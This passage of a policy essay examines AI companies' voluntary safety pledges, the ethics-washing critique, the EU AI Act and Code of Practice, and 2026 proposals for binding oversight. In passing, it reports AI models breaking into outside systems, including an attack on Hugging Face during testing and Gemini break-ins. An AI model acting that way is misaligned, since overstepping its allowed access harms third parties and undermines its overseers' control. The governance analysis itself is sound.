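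OpenAI also dropped its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta have relaxed earlier bans on military work.

The pledges to pause matter more for AGI. Under a typical early policy, the company would stop if a model reached a set level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI, for example, wrote into its Preparedness Framework in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic weakened its pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes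 that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

A conditional pledge can be useful if outsiders can check whether companies are ready to keep it. Suppose four companies each promise to pause if the other three do. If none can see what the others are doing, each waits for the rest and none stops. If independent evaluators inside all four can confirm that everyone is ready to stop, the same promises could produce a joint pause. But the companies still decide how much access evaluators get. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that they already give evaluators less than full employee-like access, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

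### Testing the charge of ethics washing

To the harshest critics, all this is what ethics washing predicts. Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, group the Asilomar principles with the industry-driven lists of the past decade and draw attention to their many wealthy and powerful signatories. Set out in steps, the charge goes roughly like this:

1. Companies publish ethical commitments when they face public anger or the threat of regulation.
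2. The commitments cost them little.
3. Politicians and the public accept the commitments instead of binding rules.
4. Once a commitment becomes expensive, the company drops it.

So the commitments leave conduct as it was and delay the laws that would have changed it.

AI companies have made commitments like these when under pressure. Google wrote its principles during a staff revolt. In September 2026, after a run of disclosures about models breaking into outside systems, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the whole arrangement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

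The second step is less reliable. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary certifications. Anthropic has kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand to lift them, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Its refusal suggests that it didn't hold those limits only to look good.

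Critics have the most trouble supporting the third step. When Trump presented the accord, he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, which is what critics fear. But the signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The White House commitments of July 2023 didn't stop President Biden from issuing an executive order three months later that made developers report their safety tests, though Trump revoked the order in 2025. An example of a legislator dropping a bill because of a voluntary commitment would be much better evidence for the critics than the absence of a law.

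The fourth step has the most support, from the reversals of Google's weapons ban and the pause pledges. A company may make a promise sincerely and drop it after rivals overtake it, so these reversals don't prove that the promises were insincere from the start. The difference matters to guideline writers because penalties might deter an insincere company, but a sincere one that is afraid of falling behind mainly needs to know that its rivals face the same rule.

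### What a promise gives other people

Defenders of voluntary commitments answer that a public promise gives employees, journalists and regulators something to hold the company to. For example, in December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute at New York University, asked Amazon for a statement on its progress towards the White House commitments and a separate accord on elections, and told the company that it would publish a report on all the signatories. Journalists did similar checks for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Some of their interviewees valued the commitments as quick prototypes that policymakers could watch in use before writing laws.

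In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety promises it made in Seoul, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The promises allowed the parliamentarians to accuse Google of breaking its word, rather than only object to the delay.

Promises help people to complain, but whether complaints change anything depends on who makes them. Google's staff won in 2018, when the company wanted to keep scarce AI researchers, but it dropped the weapons ban seven years later. Employees can also spread good practices by choosing where to work. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects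 that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with Amodei's account, though OpenAI had other reasons to make it after the attack on Hugging Face.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and it has often done so over broken privacy promises. California went further with SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

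Legally enforcing a company's voluntary promises turns them into duties, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it. With two documents, a company can limit the framework, which a court might read, to safe promises and put ambitious ones in a policy it can rewrite. To prevent this, a law has to set minimum requirements instead of only enforcing what a company wrote down.

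### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case in which ethics guidelines led to binding rules. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society. They published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and finished the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability.

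One of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the result ethics washing. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The group, which had many members from industry, softened these into "critical concerns".

More than 350 organisations tested a checklist based on the guidelines. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it wrote that the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the experts' text, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. Parts of the guidelines on oversight, robustness, data and transparency became articles of the law, while environmental wellbeing remained largely voluntary. Legislators also restored one of Metzinger's red lines by banning social scoring, with fines for violations. The Act does not ban autonomous weapons, another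 of his red lines, because it excludes military uses.

This route was slow. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, so they will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, more than eight years after the guidelines. The route also largely left out AGI. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations and strengthened them after ChatGPT became popular, so ChatGPT probably did more than the guidelines to bring the most capable models under the Act.

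### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets out duties for providers of general-purpose models in broad terms, and the Commission's AI Office then organised a code of practice to spell out how providers can meet them. The code is the closest thing to a collectively written AGI guideline with legal consequences.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting online on September 30, 2024. They included model providers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The AI Office divided the work among four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. Thirteen independent experts chaired or co-chaired the groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risks.

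The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. Participants sent written comments on each draft and discussed it in meetings. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained that this gave the industry privileged access. The final text appeared on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

Nobody voted on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The chairs decided which comments to accept, so many people gave input but few did the drafting, as with the Montreal Declaration. In the third draft, the chairs made it optional for providers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. This had been mandatory, and civil society groups objected. Under a rule like Asilomar's, a small minority could have blocked the change.

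The result is much more specific than most ethics guidelines. Under the chapter on safety and security, providers of the most powerful models assess four named risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They report to the AI Office before releasing a model and, with some exceptions, let independent evaluators test it. After a serious cybersecurity breach, they have five days to send a first report.

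By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the big Chinese developers had signed.

Signing the Code is still voluntary in late 2026, but the duties behind it are mandatory. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory can use the Code to show how it complies. Meta, which has not signed, has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions. Signing gives no immunity, and breaking a commitment in the Code leads to a fine only if the company has also broken the Act.

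Signing the Code is not a good predictor of conduct. Mistral signed it and came last in the AI Safety Index, below Meta, which refused to sign and came fourth. The index doesn't measure compliance with the Code, but its reviewers noted that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had each published or updated a fuller safety framework as European and American deadlines approached. The law seems to have influenced Meta even though it didn't sign. The participants mainly had influence by deciding what the law would mean in practice, which they could do because legislators had already decided there would be a law.

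### What would make the newest proposals bind

The 2026 proposals set out similar measures for companies, and most include outside testing. They differ much more in what happens to a company that refuses.

| Proposal | What companies would do | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Undergo tests for dangerous abilities and follow good practice | No stated penalty |
| White House accord | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | No legal consequence |
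| Paris Call | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | No legal consequence |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Submit to evaluations under a new federal regulator | The government could block dangerous models |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | Not build superintelligence | It would break the law |

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body for AGI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. According to Hindustan Times, independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board, and the industry would help pay for it. The body would avoid the argument over what AGI means by setting benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier", and it would update those scores as AI improves.

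But laboratories with frontier models would only "be encouraged to adopt best practices". By contrast, brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. If Hassabis's body had FINRA's kind of board and funding but not its compulsory membership, xAI could ignore it as easily as it can ignore a bad grade in the AI Safety Index.

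Different companies stayed out of the autumn's two joint declarations. Microsoft's chief executive went to the White House for the accord but didn't sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, as The Next Web reported. The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so it would be even harder to score than the White House commitments of 2023. Its shared alerts could still be useful, since rivals needed warnings such as one about the Gemini break-ins in May.

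Only legislation could stop a company that doesn't want to stop. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each of the three main bills before Congress early that month would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act is the strictest about release, because developers would need approval first. That would be too late for an accident during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might notice such a problem earlier. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator would have to assess models mostly by its own judgement or somebody's guidelines.

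Amodei has also outlined a law. Under it, the government could block unsafe models, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative Greg Casar thinks this is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

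None of these bills is law, and even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that a bill to slow American companies might need enough votes to override a veto. An American law wouldn't bind laboratories in China, and the Chinese government has treated Amodei's call for pacing as an attempt to hold China back. For now, none of the binding rules described here applies to a Chinese developer that sells no models in Europe.
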